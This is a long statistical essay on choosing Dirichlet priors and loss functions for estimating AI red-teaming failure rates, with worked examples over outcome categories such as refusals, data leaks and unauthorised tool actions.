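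Another argument for the Haldane prior, due to Jaynes, is based on invariance. With two outcomes, the prior is flat in the log-odds, so multiplying every candidate value of the odds by the same factor leaves its form unchanged. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* extends Jaynes's argument to any finite number of categories. The case for a prior like the Perks prior came from Berger and colleagues' attempt to repair the Jeffreys prior, described below.

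### What happens when a tester splits a category

Suppose the tester decides, after reading the transcripts, to divide "data leak" into leaks of passwords and leaks of other personal data. The system is the same and there are still six failures in thirty trials, but K is now 6. The uniform estimate of the total failure rate rises from 10/35 = 28.6% to 11/36 = 30.6%, and the Jeffreys estimate from 8/32.5 = 24.6% to 8.5/33 = 25.8%.

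More splitting pushes the estimates further:

| Outcome categories | Raw frequency | Perks | Jeffreys | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (refused, failed) | 20.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 21.9% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 22.4% | 38.8% | 50.0% |

The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure for each failure category. From the same transcripts, a team with twenty categories would report that the system fails half the time, while a team that recorded only whether the attack worked would report 22%. The Perks estimate also rises as categories are added, but it stays below 7/31 (22.6%) because the prior's total strength remains one.

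The total goes up, but the estimate for each kind of failure goes down. Under the uniform prior, the single data leak gives an estimated leak rate of 2/35 = 5.7% with five categories and 2/50 = 4.0% with twenty. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) calls this the multinomial paradox. Anyone can add empty categories, and as their number grows without limit, the Jeffreys estimates for the observed categories tend to zero.

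This is a practical problem because the system being tested seldom determines the number of categories. Red-teamers differ on whether partial compliance is one outcome or several, and they sometimes add a category when they see something new. Statisticians faced the same difficulty early on. Agresti and Hitchcock mention that Good used a uniform prior in 1953 to estimate the proportions of animal species in a population, where the investigator also starts without a complete list of categories.

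Diniz, De Bock and Van Camp, in *Characterizing Dirichlet priors*, turn the complaint into a requirement they call partition invariance. Two people who ask the same question of the same data should get the same answer, even if one of them uses finer categories. Their example of a rule that fails is always adopting a uniform prior over the categories listed. If the categories are A and B, this rule makes them equally probable before any data, but if B is divided into B₁ and B₂, it makes B twice as probable as A.

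This rule is at fault, not Dirichlet priors in general. If the prior gives B one imaginary trial and then shares that trial between B₁ and B₂, the two analyses always agree, before and after the data come in. Diniz and colleagues also prove a converse. When there are at least three possible outcomes, predictions must come from Dirichlet priors if they obey the laws of probability, rule out no sequence of results, ignore the order of the trials, learn from the data and satisfy partition invariance.

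Their theorem excludes averages of several Dirichlet priors. In one of their examples, two physicians hold different Dirichlet priors about a treatment, and a third person gives each prior equal weight. The third person's predicted cure rate is 50% if the records omit the patients' sex and higher if they include it, even though the question has nothing to do with sex. Each physician's prediction is the same either way.

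A tester can reasonably reject partition invariance for red-teaming, because it implies that the estimate for an outcome depends only on that outcome's count and the total number of trials. Diniz and colleagues concede that this is unsuitable when categories are ordered or related. Partial and full compliance are surely related, since a system that often complies partly is probably closer to complying fully than one that always refuses. But a tester who rejects partition invariance on these grounds still has no reason to want the total failure rate to depend on how many categories are listed.

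### Setting the prior on "any failure" first

To keep the total failure rate stable, the tester can choose the prior in two stages, first for whether the system fails at all and then for which kind of failure occurs. If the first stage uses a uniform prior on two outcomes, the total failure rate is (6 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 21.9% however many kinds of failure there are.

The second stage divides that 21.9% among the four kinds of failure. With a uniform prior, the six observed failures and four imaginary ones give partial compliance a share of 4/10, full compliance 3/10, data leaks 2/10 and unauthorised tool actions 1/10. Multiplying by the total gives rates of 8.8%, 6.6%, 4.4% and 2.2%. If the tester splits data leaks into two categories, the total stays at 21.9%, but the prior adds a fifth imaginary failure, so partial compliance's share falls to 4/11 and its rate to 8.0%.

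To keep these shares stable as well, the tester can spread the first stage's one imaginary failure over the four kinds, a quarter each. The two stages are then equivalent to a single Dirichlet prior of strength 2, with a prior mean of 50% for refusals and 12.5% for each kind of failure. The estimates are 78.1% for refusals, 10.2% for partial compliance, 7.0% for full compliance, 3.9% for data leaks and 0.8% for unauthorised tool actions. If the tester splits data leaks into two categories, each gets an eighth of an imaginary trial, and no other estimate changes.

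The improvement is largest for a system that rarely fails. For the mostly safe system, which fails 10% of the time, the uniform prior on five categories gives an average estimated failure rate of 20%. The two-stage prior gives an average of (3 + 1)/32 = 12.5%. This is still too high because the prior mean for failure is 50%, but a two-stage prior can use a different mean. With thirty trials, a uniform first stage estimates the total failure rate with lower squared error than the raw frequency only if the true rate is between 14% and 86%. A Jeffreys first stage, which adds half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary refusal, widens this range to 9–91%.

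Berger and colleagues recommend a prior of this kind for categories that have a natural order, such as grades from A to F. The categories are split by a chain of yes-or-no questions, each with a Jeffreys prior. Here the first question is whether the system refused, the second is whether a failure was only partial compliance, the third is whether any remaining failure was full compliance, and so on. They show that the recommended prior for this chain is the same whichever question is of interest, which is unusual with several unknowns. In the running example, this prior gives a total failure rate of 6.5/31 = 21.0%, half of which is partial compliance.

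However, the order of the questions affects the prior means, which are 1/2 for refusals, 1/4 for partial compliance, 1/8 for full compliance and 1/16 for each of the last two outcomes. Going from refusal through partial to full compliance is a natural order, but there is no obvious order for data leaks and unauthorised tool actions. With longer lists, the later categories also start from very small prior means. It may be simplest to use the chain for the ordered part of the list and share the remaining weight equally among the other categories.

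### De Campos and Benavoli's case for weaker priors

De Campos and Benavoli use squared error to examine the effect of the number of categories. For each default prior, they ask what share of all possible sets of rates satisfies their strict criterion, Σ(p − t)²/p ≤ 2/s + 1/n.

To estimate that share, they take the K systems that always produce one outcome and mix each with a system whose outcomes are all equally likely, giving the equal system weight ε. The K mixtures are the corners of a smaller copy of the space of all rate sets. If the criterion holds at these corners, it holds everywhere inside the copy, so they find the smallest ε for which it holds at the corners. The smaller copy then fills a share (1 − ε)^(K − 1) of the whole space.

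For five categories and a large sample, ε must be at least 0.605 for the uniform prior, so the share is 0.395⁴, or 2.4%. The share is 8.5% for the Jeffreys prior and 28% for the Perks prior. De Campos and Benavoli conclude that the raw frequencies become the preferred estimate at about three or four categories.

They also turn the calculation round and ask how strong a prior can be if it has to pass on at least half of the space. Their limits are:

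| Trials | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 4.83 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 8.57 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 6.19 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 6 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With two categories, all the default priors are well below the limit. With five, even the Perks prior is twice as strong as the table's limit. Sample size hardly matters with more than two categories, so de Campos and Benavoli recommend a strength that depends only on the number of categories, K: a constant divided by K. The strengths of the uniform and Jeffreys priors instead grow in proportion to K.

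There are three reasons to doubt these limits. The first is that the smaller copy covers only part of the region where the criterion holds, unless K is 2. For three categories and a large sample, the uniform prior passes on 31% of the space by their method, but integrating over the full region gives about 46%. This raises the largest strength that passes on half the space from 1.4 to about 2.5. The figures for five categories are also too low.

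The criterion is also very demanding, because a prior fails if it slightly raises the error in one of five categories, even if it greatly reduces the error in the other four. With thirty trials, the uniform prior has a lower total squared error than the raw frequencies for about 89% of all sets of five rates. A tester has reason to prefer the strict criterion if they care about one rare outcome, but not if they want a good overall picture.

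Finally, measuring the share of the space treats all sets of rates as equally likely, as De Campos and Benavoli state. The uniform prior makes the same assumption, and under it no estimate has a lower average squared error than that prior's posterior mean. A tester who believed the assumption would therefore have little reason to follow their advice against the uniform prior. The advice doesn't contradict the assumption, because their calculation counts the sets of rates on which a prior passes a strict test instead of averaging the size of the errors.

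Red-team data may not be spread so evenly, since many systems refuse nearly everything. A weak prior suits those systems too, but only because equal prior means are so far from their true rates. Compared with the raw frequencies, a prior of strength 0.49 lowers the total squared error only slightly, by 0.6% on the mostly safe system and 3% on the spread-out system. De Campos and Benavoli say that by about 15 categories their corrected estimate is almost the same as the raw frequency, and that its remaining advantage is to avoid estimates of exactly zero.

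### The dispute over defaults

Berger and colleagues also want a weaker prior when there are many categories, and their main example is a sparse table. Suppose there are 1,000 categories and only three trials, two of which fall in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half a trial to each category, 500 in all. The estimate is then 2.5/503, or 0.5%, for the category with two observations and 0.3% for the category with one. Together, the two categories that contain all the observations get only 0.8% of the probability. The uniform prior adds a full trial to each category, which lowers their share to 0.5%.

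Berger and colleagues' remedy starts with the best prior for each category on its own. To estimate only the rate of data leaks, they would merge all the other categories and use a Jeffreys prior on the two outcomes, which gives (1 + 0.5)/31 = 4.8%. Doing this for each of the five categories in the running example gives estimates that add up to 104.8%, so no single prior can reproduce all of them. They therefore look for the Dirichlet prior whose results are closest on average to these separate ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities.

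For tables of 10 to 1,000 categories and samples of 5 to 500 trials, the best weight per category is always about 0.8/K, where K is the number of categories. Rounding this to 1/K gives the Perks prior. With this prior, the two observed categories in the sparse example get about 50% and 25% of the probability, and each empty category gets 0.025%.

They also propose a version that treats the strength as unknown, gives it a prior of its own and uses the counts to inform it. Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, prefer this version. In their calculations for tables with very many categories, it rarely produced a typical total strength above 2, compared with K/2 for the Jeffreys prior. They add that no automatic prior can be expected to work with three observations and about a thousand unknowns, and that some outside guidance is then unavoidable.

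Learning the strength produces a prior that is an average of many Dirichlet priors, so by the theorem of Diniz and colleagues it can't satisfy partition invariance. A common shortcut, which uses only the most probable strength, also fails when all the trials have the same outcome. After thirty refusals in thirty trials, the most probable strength is zero, so the estimate is just the raw frequency in the case where a prior might have been most useful.

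In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) rejects both the 1/K prior and the earlier prior for a single category of interest because they are inadequate when some counts are zero. He sees no need to move away from the uniform prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2016) argue similarly in *Consensus priors for multinomial and binomial ratios* that Jeffreys and related priors can have too much influence on results for rare events in medicine. For extreme data, they recommend priors that make every possible result equally likely in advance, the property Bayes originally used to argue for the uniform prior.

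In the running example, 30 trials produced no unauthorised tool actions. This is weak evidence about whether the true rate is 1% or 0.1%, since a system with a 1% rate would also produce none in 74% of such tests. Yet after these trials, the Perks prior gives a 54% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. The probability is 19% if the other categories are merged and a Jeffreys prior is used on the two outcomes, and 3% with a uniform prior on five categories. The Perks prior gives a 24% probability that the rate is below 0.1% even before the first trial.

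Whether this is a fault depends on why the category is empty. If the agent has no tool that could do the damage, confidence in a tiny rate is correct, and the Perks prior allows for many such categories. If the agent has the tool and thirty attacks happened not to cause the damage, the confidence comes from the prior alone and may be dangerous. A red-teamer usually knows which case applies, but neither default uses that knowledge.

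Berger's example is also very different from ordinary red-teaming, which has more trials than categories. The closest cases are tests that divide the attacks very finely. If an attack category contains five trials and the tester uses five outcome categories, the prior supplies half the weight in the uniform estimate and a third in the Jeffreys estimate. With thirty trials, the shares are 14% and 8%. At that size, I think the stronger objection to the uniform prior is its effect on the total failure rate, and a two-stage prior removes that problem while still allowing a cautious estimate for an empty category.

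Neither side claims to have settled the matter. In another *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña describe the search for an overall prior as "more of a brainstorming than a systematic treatment". Berger and colleagues agree in their rejoinder, saying that after years of work they accepted they would not find a general solution. They prefer the version that estimates the prior's strength from the data to the fixed 1/K prior. Tuyl returned to the problem in *A Method to Handle Zero Counts in the Multinomial Model* (2019).

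*What Does Objective Mean in a Dirichlet-multinomial Process?* (Alvares, Armero and Forte, 2018) compares the objective Dirichlet priors from the literature in several scenarios to see how much the choice of prior changes the posterior distribution. A tester can quickly run the same check. In the running example, the uniform and Perks estimates of the refusal rate differ by only about seven percentage points, but for the empty category the uniform estimate is more than four times the Perks estimate, so any claim about that category depends mainly on the prior.

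### Reporting the range over all prior means

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, makes this kind of check part of the method. His imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the prior strength but not the prior mean. It considers every possible set of prior means and reports the lowest and highest estimates that result. Since the posterior mean is (x + s·t)/(n + s) and t can be anything from 0 to 1, the range for an outcome runs from

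x/(n + s) to (x + s)/(n + s).

At the lower end, none of the imaginary trials had the outcome in question. At the upper end, all of them did.

Walley's example is a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are unknown. In Bernard's (2006) version, in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a prior strength of 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. Before the first draw, the range is 0 to 1, which is appropriate when nothing is known about the bag's contents.

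For the thirty red-teaming trials and the same strength, the ranges are:

| Outcome | Count | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 24 | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Any failure | 6 | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Data leak | 1 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Unauthorised tool action | 0 | 0% | 6.3% |

The formula does not depend on the number of categories. Splitting data leaks into two categories leaves the range for "any failure" at 18.8% to 25%, so the method avoids the splitting problem without a two-stage prior. The ranges also show which conclusions depend on the prior mean. If a developer's limit for unauthorised tool actions is 5%, the range of 0 to 6.3% means that the choice of prior determines whether the estimate is above or below the limit.

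The tester still has to choose the strength s, which determines the width of every range, s/(n + s). With a strength of 1, the range for "any failure" shrinks to between 19.4% and 22.6%. With a strength of 5, it grows to between 17.1% and 31.4%, which includes the uniform estimate of 28.6%. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that also reports lower and upper probabilities and makes no assumption about the number of categories.

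Walley's range covers only the choice of prior mean and excludes random variation in the thirty trials, although readers may mistake it for a margin of error. If the true failure rate is 20%, the raw frequency has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points from one test to the next, which is more than the full width of Walley's range. To cover both sources of uncertainty, a tester has to compute a credible interval for each prior mean and report the lowest and highest limits.

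A more serious problem arises if the judge sometimes mislabels a trial. Walley's model allows priors under which the system almost certainly never fails. With a perfect judge, a single failure would disprove this. But if any label could be wrong, all six failures can be explained as the judge's mistakes, and the estimated failure rate can stay near 0. Under a prior that the system almost certainly always fails, the refusals can be explained the same way, and the estimate can stay near 1. The range is therefore 0 to 1 after any number of trials, however rare the judge's mistakes are.

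Allowing fewer priors narrows the range of estimates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of plausible priors to estimate how often language models fail, because choosing a single prior is often controversial. Its method is for tasks that each start in a fresh session, not for agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use. In the running example, if a tester assumes only that the prior mean for failure lies between 5% and 50%, a prior strength of 2 gives a range of 6.1/32 to 7/32, or 19.1% to 21.9%.

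## Measures of error other than squared error

Squared error penalizes a two-point overestimate as much as a two-point underestimate, and a two-point error in a rare category as much as one in a common category. Red-teamers may not see these errors as equally bad. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) points out that the ranking of competing forecasts can depend on the scoring function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that forecasters need to know this function in advance, or at least which feature of their probability distribution to report, such as its mean or a quantile.

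### Log loss and estimates of zero

Suppose a team uses its estimates to forecast the outcome of the next trial. Log loss charges the forecaster −ln q, where q is the probability they gave to the outcome that happens. An outcome forecast at 50% costs 0.69, one forecast at 1% costs 4.6, and one forecast at zero costs infinitely much. Averaging over the next trial and subtracting what someone who knew the true rates would pay leaves

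Σ p ln(p/q),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true rates and the estimates. Below, "log loss" means this difference.

The raw frequency is zero whenever a category is empty, which happens often in small samples. A category with a true rate of 0.005 is empty in 0.995³⁰ = 86% of samples of thirty, and one with a rate of 0.03 is empty in 0.97³⁰ = 40%. The mostly safe system has four rare outcomes, and 98% of such samples lack at least one of them, which makes the log loss of the raw frequencies infinite. The spread-out system leaves a category empty in only 6% of samples, but that is enough to make the average loss infinite.

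| Estimate | Log loss, spread-out system | Log loss, mostly safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | infinite | infinite |
| Perks (s = 1) | 0.077 | 0.047 |
| Jeffreys (s = 2.5) | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Uniform (s = 5) | 0.053 | 0.058 |

These are averages over repeated tests of thirty trials. On the mostly safe system, the raw frequency had the lowest squared error of the four estimates but has the highest loss here. The Jeffreys prior, which raised the squared error by 44%, has the lowest loss.

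Any prior that gives every category a positive weight has lower average log loss than the raw frequency, unless the system always produces the same outcome. A prior can meet this standard and still perform poorly. One worth a billionth of a trial per category has a loss of 0.73 on the mostly safe system, about eighteen times that of the Jeffreys prior.

Ighodaro, Santner and Brown (1982), in *Admissibility and complete class results for the multinomial estimation problem*, show that the raw frequency is admissible under log loss if the possible systems include those that always do the same thing, and inadmissible otherwise. They call this a severe form of "tyranny of boundary".

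*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) defends the infinite penalty for forecasting, where a zero for something that can happen badly understates the uncertainty. The penalty may still seem unfair, because a team that reports 0% for a category it listed seldom means that the outcome is impossible. The objection to zero is much weaker if nobody will use the number as a probability.

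The posterior mean is also the best estimate on average under log loss. Given the counts, the average loss of an estimate q is a constant minus Σ E[p] ln q, where E[p] is the posterior mean. Among estimates that sum to one, q = E[p] minimizes this loss. Ighodaro and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given prior, the same estimates are optimal under log loss and squared error.

### How much to add to each count

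Much of the work on log loss comes from data compression, where it measures how much longer a code is than it needs to be. Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981), in *The performance of universal encoding*, worked in this field, and the rule named after them adds half a trial to each count, as the Jeffreys prior does. According to van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, this rule has essentially the best worst-case performance when losses are summed over a long series of forecasts.

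A red-teamer who makes one forecast after thirty trials has a different problem, for which Krichevskiy (1998) showed that adding 0.50922 to each count is slightly better in large samples than adding half. Braess and Sauer later improved on this with a rule that adds 1/2 to a count of zero, 1 to a count of one and 3/4 to larger counts. Braess and Dette (2004), in *The asymptotic minimax risk*, give its largest expected loss in large samples as about (K − 1)/(2n), the smallest any estimate can achieve. In the running example the additions total 3.75, so the rule estimates 0.5/33.75 = 1.5% for unauthorised tool actions and 2/33.75 = 5.9% for data leaks.

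The uniform prior does worse by this standard. *How to Achieve Minimax Expected Kullback-Leibler Distance from an Unknown Finite Distribution* (Braess, Forster and colleagues, 2002) shows that its largest expected loss is ln(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)). For five categories and thirty trials this is 0.121, while the large-sample formula for the best rule gives 0.067. A system that always refuses produces this maximum loss, because the uniform prior estimates its refusal rate as 31/35, and ln(35/31) = 0.121.

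Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015), in *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*, call the estimator behind the log-loss result "ad hoc and not well understood". They find the best possible accuracy for squared error, and for all sufficiently smooth measures when the probabilities are bounded away from zero. Small probabilities also cause problems for the raw frequency. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that its log loss is low with high probability if every true rate is at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With five categories, a smallest rate of 0.5% and δ = 5%, this condition requires about 29,500 trials. No sample of thirty can meet it, though it is a sufficient condition and probably stricter than necessary.

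All these constants are chosen for the worst-case system, which may not be the one under test. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, Orlitsky and Suresh simulated six ways of generating 10,000 rates. Adding one to each count did well when the rates came from a uniform prior and poorly otherwise. Red-teaming involves far fewer categories, but the table above shows the same pattern, with the uniform prior best on one system and worst of the three priors on the other.

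A tester might also want the loss to be low in nearly every test, not just on average. Mourtada shows that this can require more smoothing. According to van der Hoeven and colleagues' account of his result, a suitable smoothing constant for K categories and confidence 1 − δ is the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/K. With five categories, the constant exceeds 1 only if the tester wants more than 99.3% confidence.

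Swapping the estimate and the truth in the loss again changes which estimator does best. Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023), in *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, note that the raw frequency does well if the loss is Σ q ln(q/p) instead of Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the true distribution and q is the estimate. This loss is infinite when an estimate gives positive probability to something that cannot happen. The raw frequency never does that, but every positive default prior does when an agent lacks the tool for an unauthorised action.

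### Squared error that gives rare categories more weight

An error of one percentage point matters more for an outcome with a true rate of 1% than for one with a rate of 50%. One way to account for this is to divide the squared error by p(1 − p), where p is the true rate, so that the same error counts about 25 times as much at 1% as at 50%. When there are only two outcomes, the raw frequency's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n, so dividing by p(1 − p) gives 1/n for every system.

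With this measure, a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior reports the raw frequency. After x failures in n trials, the posterior density is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The average weighted error of an estimate q is therefore proportional to

∫ (q − p)² p^(x − 1) (1 − p)^(n − x − 1) dp.

This is ordinary squared error averaged over a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x, so the best q is the distribution's mean, x/n. If x is zero, the integral is infinite for every q except zero, so the best estimate is zero. By the same argument, the best estimate is one when x = n. Agresti and Hitchcock give the general rule that, for a weight w that depends on p, the best estimate is E[pw]/E[w], with both averages taken over the posterior.

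Two people with the same uniform prior and the same thirty transcripts can report different failure rates if one minimises squared error and the other minimises weighted squared error. Someone who reports 0 failures in 30 as 0% may therefore still hold the uniform prior.

Dividing both errors by p(1 − p) does not change which estimate is better for a particular two-outcome system. With thirty trials, the uniform prior still helps when the true rate is between 14% and 86%. The weighting does change the averages over systems. If all true rates are equally likely, the raw frequency's average weighted error is 1/30, while the posterior mean's is infinite because the estimate never falls below 1/32, even when the true rate is almost zero.

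With more than two outcomes, the usual version of this measure is Σ(q − p)²/p. The raw frequency's error is (K − 1)/n if every outcome is possible, and the posterior mean's is

[n(K − 1) + s²Σ(t − p)²/p] / (n + s)².

| Estimate | Weighted error, spread-out system | Weighted error, mostly safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Perks (s = 1) | 0.125 | 0.137 |
| Jeffreys (s = 2.5) | 0.115 | 0.184 |
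| Uniform (s = 5) | 0.103 | 0.340 |

On these two systems, the estimates rank the same under weighted error as under plain squared error. The ranking differs for a system with one outcome at 0.1% and the other four at 24.975% each. There, the uniform prior's total squared error is 22% lower than the raw frequency's, but its weighted error is 6.8 times as large. Nearly all of the difference in weighted error comes from the 0.1% outcome.

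Braess and Dette point out that log loss is approximately half the weighted squared error when the estimates are close to the true rates. For the uniform prior on the spread-out system, the approximation is good: half the weighted error of 0.103 is 0.051, and the log loss is 0.053. On the mostly safe system it is poor, giving 0.170 when the actual log loss is 0.058. Both measures are sensitive to rare outcomes, but weighted error penalizes overestimates more heavily, while log loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. For an outcome with a true rate of 0.5%, an estimate of zero adds only 0.005 to the weighted error but makes the log loss infinite. An estimate of 1/35 adds 0.111 to the weighted error, but under log loss it does little harm beyond taking 2.4 percentage points of probability from other outcomes. Concern about rare failures therefore does not settle the choice between the raw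 frequency and a posterior mean.

The raw frequency's good result under the weighted measure also assumes that the estimates must sum to one. Olkin and Sobel (1979) impose this condition in *Admissible and Minimax Estimation for the Multinomial Distribution*, and Alam shows that without it, dividing each count by n + K − 1 instead of n is always better. With thirty trials and five categories, this lowers the weighted error by 12% on every system, but the reported rates sum to 30/34, or 88%. Few readers would accept such a table, so the condition is reasonable.

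### When underestimates cost more

A developer who overestimates a failure rate may delay a release or add an unnecessary safeguard, but one who underestimates it may release a system that leaks data. If underestimating is worse, the best estimate to report is higher than the posterior mean.

Suppose each point of underestimation costs a and each point of overestimation costs b. Raising the report q slightly saves a if the true rate is above q and costs b if it is below. The best report is where these balance, so that

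a × P(true rate > q) = b × P(true rate < q),

which gives P(true rate < q) = a/(a + b). The report is a quantile of the posterior. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) calls this measure the check loss and describes it as the most popular of the measures that lead to a quantile.

Take thirty trials with no failures and a uniform prior on two outcomes. The posterior probability that the failure rate is below q is 1 − (1 − q)³¹. If underestimates are nine times as costly, the tester needs this to equal 0.9, so

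q = 1 − 0.1^(1/31) = 7.2%.

The posterior mean is only 1/32, or 3.1%. If an overestimate of one percentage point counts as a loss of one unit, the average loss given these data is 28 units for the raw frequency of zero, 11 for the posterior mean and 7 for the estimate of 7.2%. By this measure, the posterior mean is clearly better than the raw frequency but still a poor choice.

The estimate is sensitive to how heavily underestimating is penalized relative to overestimating. With equal penalties it is the median, 2.2%. It rises to 4.4% at three to one, 7.2% at nine to one, and 13.8% at ninety-nine to one. Using a Jeffreys prior lowers the nine-to-one estimate to 4.4%. Few teams could say whether their ratio is nine to one or three to one, so it is better to publish the counts and the ratio next to the adjusted figure. Quantiles for several outcome categories also need not sum to one. A reader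 who takes 7.2% for an average and adds a safety margin will correct for underestimation twice.

### Ranking systems

Sometimes only the order matters, for example when a buyer wants the model that leaks data least often. If the tester runs the same number of trials on each system and uses the same fixed prior, the posterior means always give the same order as the raw frequencies. For two systems with counts x₁ and x₂, the difference between the posterior means is

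(x₁ + s·t)/(n + s) − (x₂ + s·t)/(n + s) = (x₁ − x₂)/(n + s).

The prior mean cancels and n + s is positive, so the difference has the same sign as x₁ − x₂, and ties remain ties. Every gap shrinks to n/(n + s) of its raw size, which is 0.86 for the uniform prior with five categories and thirty trials. The result also covers severity scores that are fixed-weight sums of the categories, because they too are linear in the raw frequencies. The upper quantile for a single category also preserves the order, because with n fixed, one more failure shifts the whole posterior upwards.

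The systems have to share the same prior, and two uniform priors are the same only if both tests use the same number of outcome categories.

When two systems have different numbers of trials, raw frequencies and Dirichlet-prior estimates can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose system A has no failures in 10 trials and system B has 2 in 100. By raw frequency, A looks safer, at 0% against 2%. A uniform prior on the two outcomes gives estimates of 1/12 = 8.3% for A and 3/102 = 2.9% for B, so B looks safer. The prior moves both estimates towards 50%, but it moves A's much further because A has fewer trials.

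That reversal depends on the prior mean. With a prior mean of 2% and the same strength of 2, A's estimate is 0.04/12 = 0.3% and B's is 2.04/102 = 2.0%, so A again ranks as safer. A prior mean above the typical failure rate penalises systems with few trials, and one below it favours them. A developer who knew which prior an evaluator used could improve their ranking by choosing how many trials to submit. Running the same number of trials on every system avoids this problem. The next section describes ranking experiments by Hariri and co-authors.

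### Which measure suits which use

Log loss is the natural measure for forecasting the next trial. It rules out the raw frequency unless every category has been seen, because the raw frequency gives unseen categories zero probability and the loss is infinite if one occurs. Forecasting many trials requires more than a single rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers the chance that at least one of many queries after release has a harm probability above some threshold. If a share r of queries is above the threshold, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ for m independent queries.

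Suppose a tester samples thirty queries and none exceeds the threshold. If each query exceeds it with probability r, the chance that at least one of the next hundred does is 1 − (1 − r)^100. Using the raw frequency for r gives a chance of zero. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean of r is 1/32, which gives 96%. The correct Bayesian forecast averages the formula over the whole posterior and gives 100/131, or 76%. Using only the posterior mean gives too high a forecast because it leaves out the possibility that r is much smaller than 1/32. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts such risks by fitting extreme-value distributions, and suggests adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

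A team choosing what to fix might rank failures by expected harm, the rate multiplied by the severity. Expected harm is proportional to the rate, so the posterior mean is the right input. The running example had one data leak and no unauthorised tool action. With raw frequencies, the tool action has an expected harm of zero however severe it would be, so it always comes last. Under the uniform prior, its estimated rate is half that of data leaks, so it comes first if it is more than twice as harmful. For these counts, the threshold depends only on the prior, and it rises to three times under the Jeffreys prior and six times under the Perks prior.

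Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit calls for the asymmetric measure, because a false assurance usually does more harm than an unnecessary retest. Suppose the limit is 5%, the prior is uniform, and a system has no failures in 30 trials. The system passes if judged by the posterior mean (3.1%), but fails if judged by the estimate that penalizes underestimation nine times as heavily as overestimation (7.2%). To pass by the second estimate, it needs 44 trials without a failure. That estimate can also serve as the upper limit of a credible interval, which a later section discusses.

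When models are compared on equal numbers of trials, the choice of estimate doesn't affect their ranking. When the numbers are unequal, the probability that one model has the higher failure rate is more informative than the two posterior means. With separate uniform priors, the probability that system A above has a higher failure rate than system B is 73%. This somewhat favors B, but it more strongly supports running more trials on A.

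## Priors built from earlier tests and from other attack categories

A tester often has information about a system that the default priors don't use, such as results for an earlier version or for other attack categories. Either can supply a prior mean and strength, but either can also make the estimates worse than the raw frequencies.

### Using an earlier test as the prior

Suppose an earlier version of a system went through m trials. If its true rates were the same as the new version's, the tester could estimate the rates from the old and new counts combined. In the formula for the posterior mean, the old shares are the prior mean and m is the prior strength, so the "imaginary" trials are real trials of the earlier version. However, the rates have usually changed between versions.

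The mostly safe system has true rates of 90%, 5%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and its raw frequencies have a total squared error of 0.0062 after thirty trials. Suppose the tester takes a prior mean of 85%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 2% from a similar system and gives it a strength of 10. The squared distance from the true rates is 0.00315, so the error is

(30 × 0.18635 + 100 × 0.00315)/40² = 5.906/1600 = 0.0037,

which is 41% lower than the raw frequencies' error. If the prior mean comes instead from a weaker predecessor with rates of 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the squared distance is 0.11415. The error is then 17.006/1600 = 0.0106, or 71% higher.

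The first prior mean misses the refusal rate by five percentage points and the second by thirty. Because the formula squares these gaps, the second has 36 times the squared distance. The second prior still adds less error than the uniform prior, which raised the error on this system by 175% at half the strength.

A prior from an earlier version also shrinks the measured change between versions, including any increase in failures that a retest may be meant to find. If the old version failed in 2% of trials and the new one fails in 10%, thirty trials and a prior of strength 10 centered on the old rate give an average estimate of (3 + 0.2)/40 = 8%.

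The old rate also has to come from the same kind of trial. A published rate for the best of 392 responses, such as the one Chouldechova and colleagues examined, would be a poor prior mean for a test of single responses, even on the same model. A rate from a stricter judge or a different list of outcome categories would also be a poor prior mean.

### Discounting old results

A tester who doubts that the old rates still apply can keep the prior mean but lower the prior's strength. An earlier test of 200 trials gives a strength of 200 at full weight, or 10 if each old trial counts as a twentieth of a new one. Statisticians call the result a power prior because the weighting raises the probability of the old data to a fractional power.

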